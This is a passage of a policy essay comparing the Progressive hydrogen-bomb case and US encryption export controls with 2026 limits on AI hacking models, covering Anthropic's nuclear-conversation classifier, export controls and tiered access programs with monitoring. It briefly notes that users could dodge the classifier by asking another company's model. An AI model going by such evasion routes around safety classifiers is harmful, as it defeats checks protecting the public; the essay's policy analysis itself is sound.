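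The government argued that Morland's article was secret because of its subject, though it did not accuse him of stealing secrets or having had access to any. It also argued that information from public sources could become dangerous, and therefore restricted, once someone had selected and combined it. The physicist Hans Bethe stated in an affidavit that the article described essential features of the bomb that were not in the public literature. In 1950, the Commission made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by Bethe on the same subject, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

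The defence replied that other countries could find the same information or already had it. In one of the affidavits that *The Progressive* later printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts said the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript and suggested that competent scientists might well reach it from public documents and ordinary physics. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, disagreed with Bethe. In *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, Morland calls Kidder the defence's "star witness".

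### Judge Warren's decision and the secret evidence

Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the Constitution sets a heavy presumption against prior restraint. But the Supreme Court had recognised a narrow exception in 1931 for facts such as wartime troop movements, and Warren thought the technical parts of the article fell within it. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. Those documents described past events, and the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened national security. In the *Progressive* case, the government also had a specific statute to rely on.

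Warren worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner. He did not believe it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that also takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren's decisive argument was that a mistaken refusal to ban publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while a mistaken ban would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but a later court could correct it. He offered the parties a panel of five mediators, and when they did not agree to it, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979.

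This reasoning is powerful but hard to limit. If one possible error is the end of humanity, almost any chance of it will outweigh a magazine's right to publish. Warren had found only that some countries might get the bomb sooner. He did not estimate how much sooner, or how likely any of them was to use it.

Much of the evidence was secret, even from the defendants. Morland and the editors chose not to apply for security clearances, so they could not read the secret filings or discuss them with their lawyers. Morland learned only after the case ended which three ideas in his article the government objected to. The editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a public radio network, that the injunction also stopped him from discussing the article's contents or confirming what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public.

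The Energy Department also classified a letter criticising the government's handling of the case. Four scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, had written it to Senator John Glenn in April 1979 to complain that the government was itself revealing secrets in court. The defence secretary's affidavit had publicly confirmed that Morland's article was broadly correct, and government weapons experts are normally forbidden to give such confirmation. The department released the letter in March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the subject.

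### The letter that ended the case

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report about hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government argued that readers could not understand the report without Morland's article, and the injunction stayed in place.

On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing much the same information as the article. The Energy Department classified the letter too, and on 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper that the order did not cover, published it in full. The government dropped both cases on 17 September, and the article appeared in *The Progressive*'s November issue.

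Both texts contained errors. A month after the article appeared, the magazine printed a full page of corrections. Morland had worked out some of them from court documents produced during the attempt to suppress the article.

The government dropped the case four days after an appeals court heard it, so the court never ruled. No higher court therefore decided whether Congress can forbid people to publish ideas they worked out themselves, or when a collection of public facts becomes secret. Warren had found the statute clear enough to apply to this article, but he did not directly address the idea that information can be born secret. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the secret court record, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

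The Energy Department argued that the law had worked because courts had issued orders in both cases. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the information had come out anyway. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether the department's main weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." The centrifuge companies' experience fits this answer.

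### Would the same rule suit AI?

The argument for extending the rule is that it would cover private discoveries that ordinary classification misses. The harm could also be very large, for example if a model produces a method for making a disease more contagious. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes would apply almost unchanged to such a finding.

People in the *Progressive* dispute already expected the problem to spread beyond nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that similar cases could arise in other technologies, such as recombinant DNA (gene splicing), which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. But it recommended negotiation rather than a wider secrecy law. McCloskey also worried about biological warfare and genetics, and wanted Congress to strike a new balance between open science and public safety. Yet his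 bill would have narrowed the nuclear law by exempting lawfully published information and anything derived from it. It would also have punished private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Existing law may already cover some of what AI models produce. As the government interprets the law, a new nuclear weapon design that a chatbot pieced together from public physics would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. It would be harder to determine whether the company had unlawfully communicated the design, because the criminal penalties depend on what the company intended or had reason to believe.

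A country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and which inspectors can track. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on controlling those materials, not information. Someone who has a working software exploit, by contrast, needs only a computer. Supporters of secrecy can fairly argue that this makes the information more important to protect, but it is also harder to protect, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it immediately and pass it on.

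A bigger objection is that civilians already use AI widely, whereas nuclear energy had no place in most Americans' lives when Congress restricted nuclear information in 1946. Even so, the 1946 rule soon got in the way of the new nuclear power industry. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that universities could teach only what they knew the government had released, and that outsiders did not dare to publish an original thought. A similar law for AI that covered "all data" about finding software flaws would restrict university courses, repair notes and ordinary error reports.

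Such a law could also make people less safe. People don't need to know how a hydrogen bomb works to be protected from one, but the developers of OpenBSD could not fix the flaw in their system until Anthropic told them about it. If information about the flaw had been secret from the moment of discovery, Anthropic would have needed permission to share it, and some of the developers might have needed security clearances to receive it.

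A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York lawyers' committee, proposed that nuclear information should be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the Commission found a positive reason to restrict it. The 1998 procedure for private discoveries partly follows this approach, since a senior official must sign a decision about particular information. That procedure is a better model for AI than the 1946 definition, but it would still do little about a discovery that someone else was about to make, as Hansen's letter showed.

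### A nuclear filter built by Anthropic

Anthropic already helps the government guard nuclear information. In August 2025 it announced a classifier that sorts conversations with its Claude models into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to distinguish legitimate researchers from people trying to learn how to build a bomb (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

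The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapon development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents, and kept other information secret. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

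Anthropic reported that in this test the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

The absence of false alarms in the test is limited evidence that the classifier would raise few in real use. The three figures are consistent only if almost three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which would leave about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still raise no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts about one time in eleven. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are also rare and mostly innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong flags than right ones.

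The classifier raised some false alarms in use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic called it an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic and said it worked well there, but the announcement gave no error rates for real conversations.

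Under this arrangement, a company enforces a limit that the state sets but does not publish. Keeping the warning signs private is reasonable, since a would-be bomb-maker could use them to avoid detection. But if the classifier flags a student's conversation, the student cannot find out which sign it matched or whether the information was already in a public library. Morland had a similar difficulty in 1979, though in his case a judge could at least read the secret evidence.

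Anthropic offered to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but other developers do not have to use it, so someone who wants to avoid the classifier can put the same question to another company's model.

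## Government attempts to restrict encryption, 1976 to 2000

Congress made nuclear weapon designs secret by law, but it never did the same for encryption. So when academics began publishing powerful new codes in the 1970s, officials relied on arms export and patent laws, and on persuasion. By 2000 they had given up most of the controls. The dispute is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than the hydrogen bomb, because encryption was also software that businesses wanted to sell and ordinary people needed for their own protection.

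### What the NSA feared

People who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published the principle of public-key encryption, which removes that need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it, so two strangers can communicate securely over an open network. (British government researchers had already discovered the principle in secret.)

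The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. According to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a paper for a National Academies panel, the agency feared that published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in their existing codes, or help them break American ones. Some American coding machines dated from just after the Second World War, and a published discovery could shorten their working lives. But Wallerstein also saw a danger in too much secrecy, because businesses increasingly relied on electronic records that a foreign agent might alter, and good encryption was one defence.

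The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without any classified material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. It had no obvious legal way to make them keep the technique secret.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's work. He warned that publishing and presenting papers on encryption could break arms export rules. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

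Hellman and two students were due to present their work at an IEEE symposium that autumn. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls thinking the penalty was about five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, believed applying the arms rules to research was unconstitutional, but warned that only a court could settle the question. According to Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, the symposium went ahead at Cornell on 10 October. Professors presented some of the students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally.

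The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. Even so, because nobody knew exactly what the rules covered, the letter led a professor to consult a lawyer and changed who spoke at a conference.

### Secrecy orders on private inventions

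In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to reveal how it worked to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office did not justify the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused protests, which the press reported widely. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October.

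The orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Defence agencies inspect patent applications, and if an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds publication and the patent. According to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*, an order lasts a year, but the government can renew it every year. The mildest orders only forbid export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. An order can cover an invention that a private person made and owns without government support.

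Inventors can claim compensation, unlike people whose private discoveries become Restricted Data. According to the official manual reproduced in BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 120*, inventors must claim it from the agency behind the secrecy order, not from the Patent Office. That agency therefore first decides what it owes.

Secrecy orders accumulate because the government rarely lifts them. Steven Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which collects Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and the office rescinded 40. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online analysis, puts the 2025 total at 6,543. Encryption probably accounts for few recent orders, since the NSA sponsored only two of the new ones from 2020 to 2024. The Navy sponsored 367, more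 than half.

The number of secrecy orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, varies widely. There were 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists has called them "a constitutional anomaly" because they seem to restrict private speech, and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

The Act would cover few of the dangerous things that AI companies discover. It applies to people who seek a patent, but a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead, and people can report or exploit a software flaw without a patent.

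### Voluntary review of research papers

The NSA also tried to influence research through the funding process. In the summer of 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that two proposals would probably produce results too dangerous to publish. They came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key system. The foundation funded both, but it required Adleman to show it any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same condition, partly because it already sent the NSA all its encryption papers when it sent them to other experts. The foundation agreed to different wording.

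That year the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find an arrangement that would cover all researchers, regardless of who funded them. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring researchers to submit every paper on encryption to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because the group, which had not sought security clearances, did not think it could judge how much secrecy the country needed.

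In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly, noting any changes it wanted and explaining them as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or accept the result.

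Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record, but it covers only papers that researchers were willing to submit. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. It also worried about reviewing papers for security while journals were reviewing them for publication.

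The scheme is the nearest precedent for the requests that the NSA made to AI companies in 2026. Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer easily to other fields, because encryption had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work as well as they did. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so officials can easily find the people to ask. But there is much more material than there was in encryption, because AI models find software flaws by the thousand.

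### Encryption software as a weapon

By the early 1990s the dispute had moved from research papers to software. American law treated encryption as a munition. Americans could make, sell and use any encryption at home, but needed a State Department licence to export it, even to offer a free program for download. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government made clear to industry that it would never allow the export of a product it could not break. A company that wanted to sell the same product everywhere therefore had a reason to weaken the encryption it sold in America too.

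In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had violated export controls, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

In April 1993 the government offered companies an alternative, the Clipper chip. It contained a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and companies could freely export products that used the chip. In return, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, divided between two agencies. Investigators carrying out a wiretap could request both parts and decrypt the conversation.

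In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone encryption device without government access. The government persuaded it to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original devices. No other company made a complete product with the chip.

Critics asked why criminals would choose a code the government had said it could read, and who would protect the store of keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Labs, found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The NSA had lent Blaze a device and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that its use was strictly voluntary. That reply missed the critics' point, since criminals could decline to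 use Clipper. The government had abandoned Clipper by 1998.

Congress asked the National Research Council to review the government's whole encryption policy, and the council published its review as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Most members of its committee had security clearances, unlike those of the 1981 study group. The committee concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without access to classified information, and that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government relax export controls gradually but keep some.

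President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996. The decisive change came in January 2000, when the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer products after a single government review and let people post public source code online once they notified the government.

### Bernstein and the licence to publish

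Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly as a protest. The government controlled encryption but not a related tool, the one-way hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can recover the original from the result. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function.

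Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle's source code, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The department replied that he needed one for all three, which was close to the compulsory review that Davida had feared. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and that June the department decided that the paper did not need a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for him under both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's, and the government appealed.

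The Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and a computer has to translate it before running it. Experts had testified that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code is different because it can make a computer do something. The majority rejected the argument that "even one drop" of function could remove the protection that speech would otherwise have. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code in order to use it rather than read it.

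Because code counted as speech, requiring a licence to export it was a prior restraint. The rules allowed officials to refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and the majority thought this limit was so vague that it was barely better than none. The judges then applied three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide on a licence for speech within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor rather than the speaker must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed.

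The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application, but they could avoid this deadline by referring it to the president, who had no time limit. Internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and the rules did not allow any appeal to a court. The judges decided the case on the lack of a firm time limit and the lack of court review. They did not rule on whether the rules also needed the third safeguard, because the Supreme Court had not settled whether it applies to every licensing scheme.

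The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not cover all software, and the majority expressed no opinion on object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The decision also did not forbid every restriction on dangerous information. The majority cited the *Progressive* case among the sources for an exception where publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, but noted that the government had not claimed that Snuffle posed such a danger.

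In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. A government lawyer had assured the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) hoped the government would keep its promises and said he would return to court if it did not.

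### Junger and the later cases about code

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted fell under its controls. He could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form.

In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The government could still regulate code because of what it does, if it showed that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back for a decision under the January 2000 rules, without deciding whether those rules or the earlier ones were lawful. The ruling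 on source code remains in force in the Sixth Circuit.

Courts have since paid more attention to what code does. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted the program's function. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), decided in February, the Third Circuit considered files for 3D-printing guns. It rejected the idea that all code is speech. It also rejected Junger's comparison of code to music, because music has no purely functional use. It said courts must ask what kind of code is involved, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company behind the files lost because it had not explained what they expressed. It has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed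 v. Davenport* (2026).

This test is hard to apply to a working exploit. A researcher who publishes the exploit's source code to explain a flaw to other researchers has a fair claim to protection, but someone who sells the same code to a criminal as a finished tool has almost none.

### Why the government gave way

The lawsuits can explain only part of the government's decision to loosen the rules. Patel suspended her own order while the government appealed, and no appeals court made a final decision against the rules. The engineer Philip Karn brought a third case, which also went back to a lower court because the law had changed, according to *Code as Speech* (Camp, 2001). Loosening the rules let the government avoid the risk of a lasting defeat, so the cases probably influenced the timing. They are also consistent with the concession on public source code, which is what the professors wanted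 to post. They do not explain why companies could suddenly export finished products. Companies sold those as object code, and the Ninth Circuit had expressed no opinion on object code.

Foreign supply explains more. Skilled programmers abroad could write encryption programs from the published mathematics. The export rules exempted most kinds of software if foreigners could already get an equivalent elsewhere, but not encryption. American companies could therefore lose sales while the buyers got encryption from foreign suppliers.

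These losses mattered more as shops and banks moved online and customers began sending card numbers over the internet. Software companies had much more influence in Washington than a few professors, although they were cautious about using it in public. Companies told the National Research Council that they had good reason to keep their complaints quiet, because they depended on the export officials' decisions. Commercial pressure and foreign supply together seem the most likely main cause, because each strengthened the other.

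The government could also give way on encryption and still collect intelligence. Encryption protects a message in transit but not on the computers at either end, so an agency that cannot break the code can still break into a computer or obtain the data from a company. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA did both and also worked to weaken encryption standards. They do not prove that officials had these methods in mind in 2000.

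Blaze points out that security experts were busy with the fight over these controls while engineers were laying the foundations of the web, and that everyone has lived with the resulting security weaknesses ever since.

### What carries over to a hosted AI model

Nobody could recall PGP once people abroad had copied it, but Anthropic could shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026. It did so because the US government had placed export controls on both models and the company could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

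The problem of foreign supply also applies to AI, but with a delay. While only one or two companies have a capability, switching off their models keeps people from using it. Once a foreign developer offers a similar model or publishes its weights, a restriction on American companies starts to resemble the encryption controls of the late 1990s. It also does additional harm, because defenders lose tools that attackers can get elsewhere.

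Commercial pressure is less predictable. Makers of encryption software mostly wanted to sell to as many people as possible, whereas an AI company can also charge for selective access. AI companies also depend heavily on the government's goodwill. In June, Anthropic cooperated with officials instead of going to court, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on the 30th. Cooperating may well have been the quickest way to restore service, but it left the legal questions unanswered. Bernstein could spend eight years in court because he had no products waiting for a licence.

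One of those questions is whether a foreign customer's use of a hosted model is an export. It may not be, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Another question is how far the speech cases would help. A ban on publishing a paper about training methods, or source code a researcher wrote to explain such a method, would closely resemble the rules Bernstein challenged. A limit on selling an automated hacking service would be easier to defend, because the customer is paying for what the service does. A model's written explanation of a flaw falls between the two, because the reader may want to understand the flaw, exploit it, or both.

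The government's other sources of intelligence made up for part of what the NSA lost when foreigners encrypted their messages. They are of little help if attackers get a powerful hacking model, because much of the damage falls on hospitals, banks and other organisations, and reading the attackers' email does not repair those organisations' software.

The safeguards in *Bernstein* would not protect someone whom an AI company turns away. The First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so Anthropic or OpenAI can take as long as it likes over an application, refuse it on vague grounds and offer no appeal to a judge. If officials ordered or coerced the company to refuse someone, that person might have a constitutional claim against the government. If officials only asked and the company agreed, the applicant would probably have nothing to challenge and might never learn of the request.

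## How AI companies choose and monitor approved users

Anthropic and OpenAI are free to choose whom they admit to their restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic invited about 50 organisations, while OpenAI let security professionals verify their identity and apply. By December both companies took applications, sorted approved users into tiers and required more proof for tiers in which the models refuse fewer requests.

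### From Project Glasswing to open applications

The first Glasswing partners were mostly US companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Other organisations had no regular way to apply. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, many of which maintain software that others rely on.

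That criterion makes good use of a small number of places, because when a company repairs a component that thousands of products contain, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. But outsiders cannot easily check how well Anthropic applied the criterion. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations had joined, but their identities remained undisclosed. There were also few places compared with the need. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

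Governments took an interest in who got access. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* mentioned reports that the White House was encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses. In June, Anthropic invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and bodies linked to NATO, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Restricted Mythos Access to Roughly 150–200 Organizations*. ENISA, which advises 27 countries on security, therefore depended on an invitation from a foreign company. An invitation to one model did not guarantee access to the next. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model at first, while the company worked with the US government on wider access.

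Since October, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only Anthropic's less powerful models. It now has three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
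| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the current models. An organisation invited to Glasswing in April therefore has access that a new applicant can get only by proving that it tests critical systems and that the tier below is too restrictive for its work.

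Approved users have not had to pay extra for the less restricted model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its partners in June, both cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million returned, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic restricts models to charge more for them, although restricted access may attract customers to its other products.

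### OpenAI's tiers, biology programs and Google

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks. In April it announced that it would extend the program to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted access to depend on verification, evidence of trustworthiness and accountability, and that the company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

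The company has found that principle harder to follow as its models have improved. In August it divided Daybreak, its wider program for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the latest of these. The company rated the model's hacking ability Critical, the top level in its framework, and initially gave it only to a select group within Daybreak Red, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI says that all Daybreak Red customers will get it eventually. In the meantime it has had to choose among customers it had already approved, the kind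 of central decision it had hoped to avoid.

OpenAI also subsidises access. Its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, compared with $10 million in its earlier cybersecurity grant program.

OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programs for biology, where the same knowledge can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, to approved users. Applicants for trusted access for biology research must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. A biologist without an institution therefore has no obvious way to get access. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences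 Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. They use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, and its other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay in place.

Google has also restricted a security model, though on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it offered the experimental Sec-Gemini v1 free to selected organisations and professionals for research.

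### One firm's application

Suppose a ten-person company does penetration testing for hospitals, which means breaking into their networks with permission and reporting how it got in. This work often requires working exploits, so the firm would apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. An administrator submits a single application with the firm's legal name, address, registration number and a description of its work. They also show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

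The firm must then show that it does this work. One piece of evidence in its own name is enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a contract, report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

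The firm must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices and outgoing network traffic, and runs background checks. Anthropic therefore relies on the firm to check each tester's background.

Anthropic's approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use the model on a hospital's systems, the firm must apply again to offer a "managed service", a process that takes about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and hospitals may receive only finished reports that those staff have reviewed. These rules stop an approved firm from reselling access, but they also prevent the hospital's technicians from asking the model follow-up questions.

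Once both approvals arrive, the administrator gives access to named members of the testing team. Administrators count towards the limit of 75, and if the firm exceeds it, everyone loses access until the firm is back within the limit. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access.

Members of the program must accept monitoring. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and by default people must be able to review those flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, does not yet support such reviews, so customers there can join only if they are exempt from data retention. Anthropic promises to log every time a person looks at retained data. It also plans a system that would store records with the customer, who would normally do the human review. This would protect a bank's secrets, but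 it would be a weaker check on a firm whose managers were misusing the model.

OpenAI similarly asks a company to identify itself and the person applying, and to describe its relationship with OpenAI and its professional use for the model. An ID check follows. OpenAI allows only defensive and authorised work, by staff who need the access, and the customer must report any suspected misuse immediately. Government users get a separate tier, which they may not use for offensive operations. If misuse of a customer's credentials leads to claims against OpenAI, the customer must cover them without the usual limit on its liability, a risk that a large bank can bear more easily than a ten-person firm.

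Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep using the most capable security models, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico sells such devices, but the precaution makes sense because a criminal could otherwise use a stolen password to skip the vetting process. OpenAI may also offer less to customers whose use it cannot observe well, such as those who reach its models through another company's platform or have an agreement that it will not keep their data.

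### How one model can serve two groups

Anthropic separates the public Fable models from the restricted Mythos models mainly with classifiers that check each request. With this approach, the company has to train only one model and can relax the checks by different amounts for different tiers. When a classifier passed a Fable 5 user's question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic told the user.

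The approach has little effect on most tasks for ordinary users. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model. With the next version, the safeguards lowered the score on a test of programming tasks from 60.9 to 55.8 percent. For version 5.2, Anthropic reports a smaller drop, from 75.3 to 74.6 percent, on a test of scientific research. People who work full-time in security would notice a much larger effect, because the safeguards concentrate on that work.

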